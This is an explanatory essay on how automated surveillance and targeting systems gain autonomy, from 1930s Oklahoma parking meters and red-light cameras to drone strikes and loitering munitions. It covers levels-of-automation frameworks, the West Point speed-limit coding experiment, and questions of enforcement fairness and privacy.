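# From Parking Meters to Pre-emptive Drone Strikes: How Surveillance and Targeting Systems Gain Autonomy Step by Step

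## How a machine's independence is measured

Automated surveillance and targeting systems are machines that watch people, vehicles or airspace and act on what they detect, or help an official act on it. The coin parking meter is an early and very simple example. Later ones include red-light cameras, ships' guns that can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an order, software that ranks people for investigation or attack, and loitering munitions, which are armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves when they hit a target. Each took over some task from a traffic warden, police officer, gunner or intelligence analyst, and most left other tasks with people. Since the 1970s engineers, and later lawyers and military researchers, have built scales to rate how much such a machine does by itself. A red-light camera is complicated enough to show where these scales differ.

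### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do, following rules that its makers wrote or that it learned from data. Autonomy is how far a system carries out a task without human input while it runs. A red-light camera automates the job of an officer at a junction. Its autonomy depends on which steps a person still has to do between a car crossing the line and the owner receiving a notice in the mail.

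Writers use "autonomous" in at least two ways. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz call a machine autonomous if it performs a task without human input once someone has switched it on. Marra and McNeil use a stricter definition in *Understanding "the Loop"* (2013), a law-review article on military drones. They say an automated process replaces a manual routine with a fixed sequence of steps, while an autonomous machine has some independence in setting and pursuing goals. According to *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for members of the UK Parliament from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, the British defence laboratory Dstl similarly reserves the term for systems that use artificial intelligence to choose their own course of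 action and can respond to situations nobody programmed in advance.

A land mine is autonomous under the first test but not the other two, so a promise to regulate "autonomous" machines means little until the speaker defines the term. The plain sense is more useful for comparing machines across several decades because it does not require deciding how intelligent a device must be to count as autonomous.

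### Three stages and a loop

A traffic fine and a missile strike involve roughly the same steps. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti et al., 2015) divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. Surveillance covers detection, up to the finding that an offence may have occurred. Analysis identifies the suspect, decides guilt or innocence and sets the penalty. Action carries out the penalty, which can range from a ticket to an execution. In an attack, the corresponding steps are detecting something, deciding what it is and whether to strike it, and striking.

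A red-light camera system starts with surveillance. A sensor triggers when a vehicle enters the junction on red, though many systems ignore the first 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of the red phase as a grace period. The camera photographs the vehicle as it enters the junction and again inside it, and the system logs the date, time and speed. In the analysis stage, software reads the number plate and looks up the registered owner's address. A ticket is then printed and posted to the owner. Hartzog and colleagues also describe a more fully automated version, in which the software retrieves the owner's driving record and adjudicates the case by algorithm, and an official gives the result only a cursory check to limit errors.

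Dividing the process into surveillance, analysis and enforcement helps to explain why automation spreads, and how a system can become fully automatic without anyone intending it. Hartzog and colleagues observe that automatic surveillance yields far more information at a lower cost, which raises the question of whether analysis must also be automatic to keep up. If automatic analysis then flags many more violations, the same question arises for enforcement, because an agency that knows of thousands of offences and doesn't act on them starts to look indifferent to the law.

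The other common term is "the loop". Marra and McNeil trace it to John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist who described a fighter pilot's decisions as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd argued that a pilot who completes the cycle faster and more accurately than an opponent disrupts the opponent's cycle. Engineers applied the model to machines, and the debate about drones adopted it from them. Marra and McNeil concede that the model is a simplification, because the steps overlap and feed back into one another.

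A person can stand in three positions relative to the loop:

- **In the loop:** nothing happens until a person approves it. An official looks at the two photographs and presses a key before the ticket goes out.
- **On the loop:** the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. Tickets leave at the end of the day, and an official can pull any of them before then.
- **Out of the loop:** no person can approve or stop the individual action. The pictures go straight to the printer. The owner may still contest the fine afterwards, but by then the machine has acted.

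These terms describe a person's position in the process, not how closely that person pays attention. An official who clicks through several hundred photographs an hour is in the loop by definition, but may contribute nothing. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. Hartzog and colleagues cite the legal scholar Danielle Citron for the finding that people rely on automated decisions even when they suspect the system has malfunctioned. A person's position also applies to only one task at a time. Nobody is in the loop for the camera's surveillance, since no official approves each photograph before it is taken.

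### The ten levels

The best-known scale of machine independence came from work on underwater robots. In the 1970s, human divers were nearing the limits of depth and safety, and engineers could not yet build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the options in between, in which an operator at the surface and a computer share control of a vehicle, its sensors and its mechanical arms.

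A machine can't be classed as simply manual or automatic if control passes back and forth between it and its operator. One example is a robotic arm that was under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and pressed a button to record the position, then recorded a grip, a half turn and a pull. When the program ran, the arm checked the force of the pull. If it met more resistance than the operator had set, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm turned it again. Otherwise, the arm stopped and returned control to the operator, who could also take over at any point.

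Sheridan and Verplank's scale divides a machine's independence into ten levels. The original filled three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version. The examples below apply each level to the decision of whether to fine the owner of a car that ran a red light.

| Level | What the computer does | The same thing for a red-light fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer watches the junction and writes the ticket |
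| 2 | Lists every possible action | Software shows all lawful responses to a recorded crossing |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | It leaves "fine" and "warning letter" |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a fine |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The ticket goes out when an official presses "approve" |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The ticket goes out after 48 hours unless an official cancels it |
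| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The official gets a list of the tickets sent |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The official can look up the list |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports the cases it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The official has no part in the process |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because a case that nobody looks at then results in a fine instead of no action. The step looks small on paper because the same official can use the same screen and software at both levels.

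Suppose a camera flags 500 crossings a day, 2 per cent of them wrongly, and an official has time to examine 200. At level 5, the official must approve each ticket, so the city can send at most 200 a day. The official sees about four of the ten mistaken flags, which cause harm only if the official wrongly approves them. At level 6, tickets for the 300 unexamined cases go out automatically, so about six innocent owners receive fines that no person considered, even though the camera is as accurate as before. The agency has reasons to prefer this arrangement, because it collects more fines and has no backlog. If the veto period were a few seconds instead of 48 hours, as it might be with an incoming missile, an operator might have the formal power to stop the machine but no time to form a view.

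The ladder measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the computer leaves open, levels 5 and 6 concern the person's consent, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the person is told afterwards. Marra and McNeil describe levels 6 to 9 as leaving the human varying degrees of approval or veto, but as the condensed table is worded, only level 6 contains a veto. From level 7 upwards, the person has no say in the individual action, however well informed they are. A complete list of yesterday's actions is much more useful to an official, who can withdraw a wrong ticket, than to a gunner reviewing engagements.

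### Four functions, each to its own degree

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the main revision of the scale, and Sheridan helped to write it. It aims to help designers choose which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each function has its own level of automation, so a system gets a profile of four levels instead of one score. The designer then considers how a given profile affects the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills of the people who work with the system. The designer also considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

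The four functions match the three stages of Hartzog and colleagues, except that "analysis" in the legal scheme covers two of the engineers' functions. One is working out what a photograph shows, for example, and the other is deciding what should follow from it. A machine can be very good at the first even when it should not be doing the second.

Graded this way, the red-light camera looks lopsided:

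- *Acquiring information* is fully automatic. Nobody aims the camera or chooses which car to photograph.
- *Analysing it* is highly automatic. Software compares the time of crossing with the signal, applies the grace period, reads the plate and finds the owner. It has no way of knowing that the driver pulled forward to let an ambulance through.
- *Selecting the decision* varies. Where an official must approve each ticket the camera sits at level 5. Where an algorithm adjudicates and the official only hears about it, the setting is 7 or higher.
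- *Implementing the action* is highly automatic, since printing and posting need no judgement.

Two cities could buy identical cameras and differ only in the third setting. A resident would need to know that setting to tell whether the machine or the city fines people, and could not work it out from an average of all four.

Military engineers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory independently developed a similar scheme. Their eleven-level scale runs from 0 for a remotely piloted vehicle to 10 for a fully autonomous one, and describes each level separately for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Marra and McNeil explain that a machine might be at level 10 in observing, aware of everything in the battlespace, and at level 5 in deciding, where it can plan a path and avoid collisions but needs people for anything larger. They add that a machine's level of autonomy can change during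 use. Operators of the Predator and Reaper, the best-known American armed drones of the period, could choose among three flight modes: manual, semi-autonomous with monitoring, and pre-programmed.

### Uncertainty, discretion and what is at stake

None of these scales accounts for the machine's surroundings. Marra and McNeil account for them with three attributes of autonomy, which are meant to distinguish a machine that can cope with its surroundings from one that only runs unattended. They illustrate the attributes with an imaginary robot called Hal, which has orders to travel a mile down a road and finds a boulder in the way.

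The first attribute is how often an operator must interact with the machine. At one extreme, Hal needs continuous steering, and at the other, someone presses "go" and leaves. The second is tolerance for uncertainty in the environment. Without sensors, Hal cannot detect the boulder, but a better version can get around obstacles whose size and shape its programmers did not anticipate. The third is assertiveness, the freedom to change the plan to complete the mission. Suppose Hal normally considers only actions with at least a 90 per cent chance of success, and the only way past the boulder is a jump with an 80 per cent chance. An unassertive Hal stops and calls for help, while an assertive one lowers its threshold and jumps, accepting a one-in-five risk of damaging itself or whatever is nearby.

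The red-light camera scores high on the first attribute and close to zero on the other two. It can run for weeks without an operator, but it works only at the junction its installers measured and does not change its angle when mud covers a number plate. By Marra and McNeil's standard, it is only automated. They classify the early Tomahawk cruise missile the same way, because it needed almost nothing from its operator after launch but could fly only over terrain already mapped into its memory, towards a target fixed before launch.

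Tolerance for uncertainty is the most useful attribute for comparing such different machines, because the same degree of independence can be safe in one place and reckless in another. A machine that applies a fixed rule about a painted line and a red light will meet few surprises, but one that applies an equally simple rule in a market square will meet them immediately. Assertiveness is also a concern, for a different reason. A highly assertive machine may finish more missions, but its designers will have had less say in how it does so.

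Scharre and Horowitz argue that people use "autonomy" for three separate ideas and tend to conflate them: the command relationship between person and machine (in, on or out of the loop), the complexity of the machine, and the type of task it performs. These vary independently, so a very simple thermostat can work all day without supervision, while a sophisticated program may do nothing until someone presses a key. On complexity, they note that "automatic" usually describes plain mechanical responses, such as those of a toaster or a trip wire, "automated" describes more elaborate rule-based systems, and some writers keep "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict by inspecting the code, though there is no clear boundary between the three terms.

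Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster. Both are out-of-the-loop devices once active and both rely on a simple mechanical switch, so they match on the first two dimensions and differ only in their task. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task it does autonomously. They list the separate tasks within a single attack: finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, setting priorities among them, selecting one, aiming, timing the shot, steering towards the target and detonating. Few people would feel the same about a weapon that steers itself to a target someone has picked and a weapon that picks the target, though both are "autonomous" in some function.

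### The case against levels, and the reply

By 2012 the US Department of Defense had paid for many studies that sorted unmanned systems into levels of autonomy. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed a large number of them in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The report called them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and recommended that the department abandon levels altogether.

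The board objected that levels draw attention to the computer, when performance depends on how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that levels give the impression that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades and that a class of vehicle can operate at one grade for a whole mission. A real system performs several functions at once, some delegated and some waiting for a person, so it occupies several levels at the same moment. The board also reported that where programme managers treated the levels as a roadmap and expected each new version to reach a higher level, they got machines with more functions but no more resilience.

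The Defense Science Board thought the armed forces were making too little use of proven autonomy, such as automatic take-off and landing, because of poor design and operators' lack of trust. It proposed that designers stop using levels and instead examine three things: which users at which rank of command the autonomy serves, how the division of labour shifts between phases of a mission, and what trade-offs the autonomy creates elsewhere in the system. A typical trade-off is brittleness. A machine tuned for situations its designers understand gives more precise results in those situations but fails more abruptly outside them. For example, a red-light camera set up for one junction would have this problem after a road crew moved the stop line.

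Scharre and Horowitz, writing three years later, found that different authors' levels rarely match, and gave this as a reason for their three dimensions. Researchers who study operators have also criticised the levels on empirical grounds. David Kaber of North Carolina State University wrote a critical essay on frameworks of types and levels to open a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* described for engineers. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating. Both want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real installations face.

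Levels have survived these criticisms, and their defenders have a decent case. Before levels, designers commonly gave a job either to the person or to the machine. The abstract of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999) presents intermediate levels as an alternative, in which an operator who keeps some part in the work stays aware of what is going on and performs better when something fails. Designers need a scale to aim for an intermediate level. Sheridan and Verplank also offered the ten levels as a catalogue of design options, never as a grade for whole machines, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. The four-function model dealt with one of the board's objections twelve years before the board raised it, since rating each function separately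 lets a system be at several levels at once.

Governments and industries still find levels convenient. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and Hartzog and colleagues suggest that traffic enforcement could be graded similarly, based on who watches, who reviews, whether the process runs at machine speed and whether any person is present. The UK Ministry of Defence uses five broad levels, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous". The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that experts dispute where some systems belong on such a spectrum, and that one system may have several modes that need different amounts of human input.

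The board is right about whole machines, because a single number for a drone or a city's camera programme averages things that shouldn't be averaged. Its objection is much weaker against a scale for one function at one moment. There is a clear difference between a ticket that an official must approve and one that goes out unless an official cancels it. A city can write this difference into a contract, and it determines whether people get tickets when the official is off sick. Anyone who drops levels entirely still needs another way to state that difference.

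### Six systems, five questions

Most of these scales leave out two important distinctions. They don't separate machines that record what has happened from machines that predict what may happen, or mistakes that can be corrected from those that can't. A red-light camera records a crossing, but software that flags a person as a likely militant makes an inference, and an official who wants to check it has no photograph of the fact. Parasuraman and colleagues count the consequences of an error among their secondary criteria, and Scharre and Horowitz treat risk as part of the type of task, but neither considers reversibility separately.

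Five questions are enough to sort most systems: which of the three stages the machine runs, who must act for it to proceed, whether it observes or predicts, how open its setting is, and how reversible the harm it can cause is.

A coin meter and a signature strike make the best test of the scale because the meter ranks as more autonomous, the opposite of what one would expect. The meter's one task is to count down paid time and show when it has run out. Nobody approves the countdown and no official can veto it, so the meter is at level 10 for that task. It cannot detect whether a car is in the space, so an officer has to walk past, see the flag and the car, and write the ticket. A refund corrects any mistake.

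A signature strike is an attack on people whose identity is unknown, chosen because their behaviour fits a pattern. Scharre and Horowitz describe the armed drones that carried out such strikes as having relatively little automation, with a person in control of any use of weapons. People flew the aircraft, watched the video, judged that the pattern meant hostility, gave the order and released the missile. For the decision to kill, the system therefore ranks near the bottom of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. Yet it acts on a prediction, in places where families live, and its errors cannot be undone. Ranking machines by autonomy alone would make the parking meter seem more dangerous than the armed drone.

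The other four systems fall between these two on some questions and beyond them on others. The loitering munition entry covers models that choose their own target by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings the weapon treats as a target.

| System | Stages the machine runs | Who must act for it to proceed | Observes or predicts | Setting | Reversibility of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
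| Coin meter | Counts paid time and shows when it ends; an officer does the rest | Nobody, once the driver has paid; an officer, for a fine | Observes | Closed: one parking space | High: a refund |
| Red-light camera | Surveillance; in end-to-end versions also analysis and action | An official who approves the ticket, or nobody | Observes | Narrow: one junction, open to all traffic | High: a refund, if the owner contests the fine |
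| Air-defence battery in automatic mode | All three | Nobody; an operator may have seconds to stop it | Observes, and projects the path of what it tracks | Bounded airspace that friendly or civilian aircraft may enter | None if it hits a crewed aircraft |
| Signature strike | None by itself; machines supply video and guide the missile | Drone crew, analysts and commander | Predicts, from behaviour | Open: homes, roads, markets | None |
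| Software target list | Analysis, as far as a proposal | People who approve the target and carry out the attack | Predicts, from data | Open: a whole population | A name can come off the list; nobody can undo a strike |
| Loitering munition that picks its own target | All three, after launch | Whoever launches it, then nobody | Observes, by matching a target profile | Open: whatever enters the search area | None |

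## Parking meters, traffic cameras and fines without an officer

### A clock at the kerb

Before Oklahoma City had parking meters, its traffic police timed parked cars with chalk. A patrolman marked a tyre, came back after the time limit, and wrote a ticket if the mark's position showed that the car had not moved. Drivers destroyed this evidence by wiping off the chalk or rolling the car forward a little. By 1932, a survey rated police enforcement of the limits as only 5 to 10 per cent effective, according to *Oklahoma and the Parking Meter* (Fischer and Smith, 1969). The number of motor vehicles in the state had grown from about 3,000 in 1913 to more than 550,000 in 1930, while the space downtown stayed much the same.

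Carl Magee, a newspaper editor who chaired the Chamber of Commerce's traffic committee, wanted a machine to time parked cars. In 1933 he sponsored a contest for engineering students at what is now Oklahoma State University, and the entrants used old alarm clocks for their mechanisms. None of the models ran smoothly enough, so H. G. Thuesen, a professor there, and his former student Gerald Hale designed one themselves and built it in ten days. The driver put in a coin and turned a lever, which wound the clockwork. One window showed whether the time had run out, and another showed the last coin, which exposed anyone who had used a metal slug. At first, the manufacturer's own version let drivers raise the flag without losing the coin by turning the handle only part of the way, so they could reuse the same nickel.

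The city installed 175 meters on 16 July 1935 and charged five cents an hour. The meters automated only the timing. Officers still wrote the tickets, and a judge heard any complaint.

The officers and judges used their discretion freely. Police Chief John Watt told his men to stop nobody until the public had got used to the machines. The Reverend C. H. North, the first driver the police charged, said he had gone into a store for change and come back to find a ticket on his windscreen. The police judge dismissed the case. The same judge suspended a $3 fine to give Mrs C. W. Alley time to sell her chickens and pay it. When the owners of two small British Austins parked both cars in one space, a patrolman had to decide how to handle a case that the ordinance's drafters had probably not foreseen.

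The meters, or the officers reading them, also made mistakes. On 2 August District Judge Clarence Mills, who had signed an order two weeks earlier that briefly shut the meters down, paid a nickel for a one-hour space and went to lunch. He returned 27 minutes later to find a ticket for overtime parking. At police headquarters a captain agreed that something must be wrong with the meter and took the ticket from him. A faulty meter affects one parking space, and Mills could spot the error because he knew how long he had been away. A faulty camera that sends its tickets by post can affect many drivers, who have no similar way to spot the error.

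Other cities soon bought meters. By the early 1940s, US cities had more than 140,000 metered spaces, according to Hagley, a museum and library of business history.

### From the windscreen to the letterbox

A parking meter is useless for enforcement unless someone walks past to check it. Traffic cameras removed the need for that patrol, and the software behind them then took over most of the office work. The table follows each task from chalking tires to a camera system that handles the whole process.

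| Task | Chalk | Coin meter | Camera with human review | End-to-end camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure time, speed or position | Officer | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Notice the breach | Officer | Officer | Machine | Machine |
| Find out who pays | Officer | Officer | Software, from the number plate | Software, from the number plate |
| Decide to impose a fine | Officer | Officer | Official | Software |
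| Deliver the ticket | Officer | Officer | Printer and post | Printer and post |

Finding out who should pay a fine was more a legal problem than a technical one. A photograph of a number plate identifies the car but not the driver. To prove who was driving, a prosecutor needs a witness, an admission or a clear picture of a face, all of which take human work. A law that makes the registered owner liable removes the need for that proof, and software can find the owner's address by looking up the plate in a single record. The model for this rule was parking enforcement, where the driver is usually absent when an officer writes the ticket.

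Strict liability was a second legal simplification that helped. Speeding is a strict liability offence, which, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* explains, requires no proof of intention or even knowledge. If the law also holds the owner responsible, a speeding case requires only a measured speed, a limit and a plate, all of which a computer can process. However, an owner who lent the car to someone may have to prove it.

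Automation also changes how mistakes happen and how people contest them. Hartzog and colleagues point out that an automated system reacts to the same input in the same way every time. They count this consistency as a benefit, and it is one when the system is right. But a camera that reads three miles per hour too fast will do so for every passing car until a technician recalibrates it. The owners get a letter days later about a moment they have no reason to remember, so few of them are in Judge Mills's position. Those who do object must spend their own time on it, although the agency spent almost none on accusing them. Hartzog and colleagues compare this to voicemail systems that make callers work through menus and wait on hold before they reach a person.

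In some places the company that supplies the cameras also processes the pictures and issues the citations, so an official who wants to know why the system flagged a car may have to ask the company.

### Crashes, and the road past the camera

The main argument for speed cameras is that they prevent injuries. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) cites earlier research in which fixed cameras cut fatal and injury crashes on main urban roads by 47 per cent. It also cites Seattle's programme, which reported 18 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists at 17 camera sites and 5 per cent fewer along 100 adjacent stretches of road.

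Before-and-after crash figures tend to overstate a camera's effect. Cities often install cameras where crashes have recently been unusually frequent, and such runs usually end on their own. Suppose a street averages ten injury crashes a year and gets its camera after a year with fifteen. If the next year brings the usual ten, the camera appears to have prevented a third of the crashes even if it did nothing. Researchers correct for this by comparing camera sites with similar streets that have no camera.

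The adjacent stretches in Seattle became slightly safer, which is rough evidence that the cameras did not simply move crashes down the road. Crashes could move if drivers braked for a camera and sped up again once they were past it, which researchers call the kangaroo effect. Drivers may have stayed slow for longer than sceptics expected, or all of Seattle's streets may have been improving a little. If the improvement was citywide, about 13 of the 18 percentage points would be attributable to the cameras.

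*Data Enforced* (2021) used data from vehicles in traffic to study speeds along a whole stretch of road at a camera site on DC 295, a Washington DC freeway with a limit of 50 miles per hour. Before installation, about 5 per cent of vehicles were going fast enough to get a ticket. In the camera's first month, 2.2 per cent of vehicles got one, so more than half of the former offenders had already slowed down. After a year the rate was below 1 per cent, and the average speed matched the limit. These figures compare one site before and after installation, so other changes on the road could have contributed, but a slow trend would not easily explain the drop in the first month.

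The evidence is good enough to conclude that cameras slow drivers nearby and probably prevent some injuries there. The size of the reduction in injuries is much less certain than a figure like 47 per cent suggests, and it will vary by road.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit seems like the easiest law to automate, since enforcing it means comparing two numbers. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* by giving 52 programmers the same record of a car journey. Working alone, each had to write a program that would count the violations and issue mock tickets.

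Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes how the experiment was set up. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and they had two weeks. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled a second file of realistic speed limits by hand. They gave three groups of programmers different instructions, telling the first to implement the letter of the law. For the third group, they wrote a detailed specification, had a computer scientist and an attorney check it, and explained it aloud.

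According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the students' programs issued anywhere from no tickets for the hour-long commute to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. Some students who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since most officers tolerate speeds five to ten miles per hour over the limit.

Programmers can get such different counts from the same data without making an arithmetic error. In an invented example, a sensor records a car's speed once a second on a road with a limit of 50 miles per hour. The car does 53 for 90 seconds, drops to 49 for five seconds, and then does 57 for a minute.

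| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 50 is an offence | 150 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 50 is an offence | 2 |
| The same, but a dip of under ten seconds does not end the stretch | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 55 is an offence | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 60 is an offence | 0 |

The statute only sets a limit of 50. Its drafters had no reason to define when one offence ends and the next begins, because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket. When speed is measured continuously, someone has to define this, and in the experiment that person was a student with no legal training. Each of the five rules is a decision about how harsh the law should be. The program then applies the programmer's decision equally to everyone, which makes it easy to overlook that someone made a choice.

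The timing of the decision also matters, because an officer can see the circumstances before deciding whether to be lenient, while a programmer has to foresee them. The Prius's driver sometimes exceeded the speed limit on hills even with the cruise control set exactly to it. An officer would probably excuse this, but a program will do so only if its programmer made an allowance for hills.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All of them said no except one, who would accept it if she could add a secret exception for herself.

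The experiment was a class exercise with one car and one journey, and a commercial supplier would presumably test its software more thoroughly. But better testing would not have removed the disagreement, because most of the programs did what their makers intended, and the makers had interpreted the law differently. The researchers therefore recommended that a standards body set rules for automated enforcement and that agencies keep the code open to inspection. They also warned against leaving outside contractors to translate the law into code, since apparently minor details needed a decision from someone with the authority to make rules.

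Adding a lawyer to the team may not be enough to prevent errors when law is turned into code. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik et al., 2024) tested this with a harder text, an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code. Fifteen teams each built a tool that would take a user's circumstances and report how the statute applied. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of the work. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. The sample was small and the participants were students, so the study is weak evidence of how often professional products fail.

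Escher and colleagues cite a government scheme that made similar mistakes, Australia's Robodebt, which used inaccurate assessments of welfare eligibility to charge people with debts they did not owe. As in the experiment, the errors tended to be too harsh. Later reviews blamed the scheme's poor design partly on a wish to be tough on welfare and save money, which may also explain the rushed development and lack of testing.

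A program can also be designed to depart from a rule. *Inside Baseball* (2026) identifies a deliberate gap between the clear rule for balls and strikes and the version that the automated system enforces. The paper compares this with an older debate among legal scholars about "perfect enforcement", the use of technology to hold everyone to the letter of a rule. Many of those scholars opposed it even for simple rules such as speed limits. They argued that some disobedience is productive, that emergencies call for human judgement, and that ordinary social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking.

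The Oxford Uehiro Centre rightly distinguishes two complaints about automated fines. One is that a system may get the facts wrong, which better sensors can fix. The other is that it may accurately record and punish something that most people, including most police officers, would have let pass, a problem that better sensors make worse.

### How the caseload drives automation

Hartzog and colleagues argue that automating one stage of enforcement puts pressure on the next. The Washington figures can be used to estimate how much. Suppose a road carries 50,000 vehicles a day and a new camera flags 2.2 per cent of them, or 1,100 cases. Reviewing each case for one minute would take more than 18 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than two officials. A city with a hundred such cameras would need more than two hundred full-time reviewers.

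The agency can hire people to review the cases and pay them out of the fines. It can raise the speed at which the camera triggers, which means tolerating some speeding. It can let some cases lapse. Or it can have software make the decision and ask an official to glance at the result. The last option costs least and leaves no backlog, so it is the easiest to defend in a budget meeting. An agency can adopt it just to get through its cases, even if nobody there thinks a machine ought to judge drivers.

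Letting cases lapse is harder than it used to be. When patrolmen marked tyres with chalk, most overstayers got away with it and nobody had a list of them. Cameras create that list, so an official who ignores 900 of 1,100 recorded offences may be asked to justify fining the other 200 drivers. Hartzog and colleagues ask whether designers should build some tolerance into the sensor, so that minor breaches are never recorded. They would rather deliberately keep some inefficiency in the process than write fixed rules for forgiving offences.

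The pressure can ease as drivers adapt. On the same imaginary road, a citation rate of 1 per cent after a year would leave 500 cases a day, fewer than half the original number. But that applies to a fixed camera whose position regular drivers know. An agency that adds new sites or moves its cameras will keep catching drivers who have not adapted.

Detection also keeps getting cheaper, and each saving adds cases at the next stage. In 2014 the security company Knightscope advertised a patrol robot that, according to press reports cited by Hartzog and colleagues, could scan 1,500 number plates a minute at an estimated $6.25 an hour, a dollar below the US federal minimum wage. At 90,000 plates an hour, software that misread one in 10,000 would produce nine false readings every hour. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* argues that fixed cameras are expensive to buy and maintain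 and that agencies lack the staff to ticket drivers on the spot. It proposes a system on an ordinary phone that estimates speeds, identifies vehicles and reports them automatically.

### Revenue and fairness

Critics of traffic cameras often say that cities install them for the money. Critics said the same about parking meters, with some basis. Oklahoma City's tax base shrank by 28.8 per cent in three years during the Depression, and its city manager, Orval Mosier, needed $200,000 a year in new revenue. He expected $75,000 of it to come from an eventual 1,000 meters, or $75 per meter. The first ones cost the city $23 each, so on his estimate a meter would pay for itself in about four months. Cities with no cash could get meters from Magee's company by giving it 85 per cent of the takings until the meters were paid for.

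Magee had expected a court to object if the city charged rent for public streets, so he presented the nickel as a small fee for regulating traffic, and the city defended it that way in court. The district judges accepted this in July 1935 but said the fee would be exorbitant if the meters kept collecting as much as they had on the first day. Magee replied that he could set the meters to take a smaller coin. In 1937 the Oklahoma Supreme Court upheld the ordinance as a regulatory measure and indicated that it might have ruled differently if the ordinance had been meant to raise revenue.

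Enforcing for safety is hard to distinguish from enforcing for revenue, because one camera can do both. Supporters of cameras can fairly argue that people who break the rules should pay for enforcement, rather than everyone. Opponents can answer that a city that depends on the fines has a reason to put cameras where they catch the most drivers, whether or not people get hurt there. The Washington data suggest that most violations at an effective camera stop within a year, so a city's response to the lost income is a practical way to judge its motives. A city that wants safer roads should welcome the loss, while one that has already budgeted for the money will be tempted to find new offenders.

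The strongest fairness argument for cameras is the racial disparity in police ticketing. *Location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (marojejian, 2025), a post on an online discussion site, quotes a study in *Science* that used records from the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida to measure drivers' actual speeds instead of relying on police reports. The study found no discernible difference in how white and minority drivers drove. Yet police, using the same discretion that let the Reverend North off, were 33 per cent more likely to cite minority drivers than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and their fines were 34 per cent higher.

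A speed sensor applies one threshold to every car. A fine sent by post also avoids a roadside stop, which can become dangerous for the driver or the officer. These benefits depend on police making fewer traffic stops once the cameras are installed, so that a more even process replaces a biased one. If police make as many stops as before, drivers in heavily policed areas face both the cameras and the stops.

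The evenness of automated enforcement also has limits. Somebody chooses where the cameras go, and a district with more of them will produce more fines even if its residents drive no worse. A flat fine that annoys one household may use up another's grocery money, and a camera can't give anyone extra time to raise it. An officer can also take a drunk driver off the road that night, while a driver caught by a camera keeps driving and gets a fine in the mail later.

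These objections mostly concern placement, the size of fines and the right of appeal, which a city can change without removing the cameras. Bias in thousands of separate roadside decisions is much harder to correct. The case for cameras is therefore stronger than the case for patrols for an offence as measurable as speeding, provided that the city publishes its threshold and makes a wrong ticket as easy to cancel as it was to send. Harry Surden, the legal scholar who moderated the discussion of the West Point experiment, similarly thought that appealing an automatic copyright takedown on platforms like YouTube should be as easy as the takedown itself.

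### Getting used to being watched

A single photograph of a number plate at a junction does the car's owner very little harm. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan argue in *Privacy Nicks* (2023) that this is why the law handles such intrusions badly. They define a privacy nick as a use of technology that makes more information about people known or used but carries little or no risk of immediate harm. Legislators and judges overlook nicks and respond to what the paper calls "chops", intrusions serious enough to cause alarm or a lawsuit.

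The argument is that American privacy law measures a violation partly by what people reasonably expect, and people who live with cameras for a few years come to expect them. The standard that a court applies to the next device therefore drops, even though no court or legislature decided to lower it. People get used to that device too, and the standard drops again. Courts contribute to this by looking for a definite harm, treating consent or public exposure as a waiver, and examining each intrusion separately without adding up the total.

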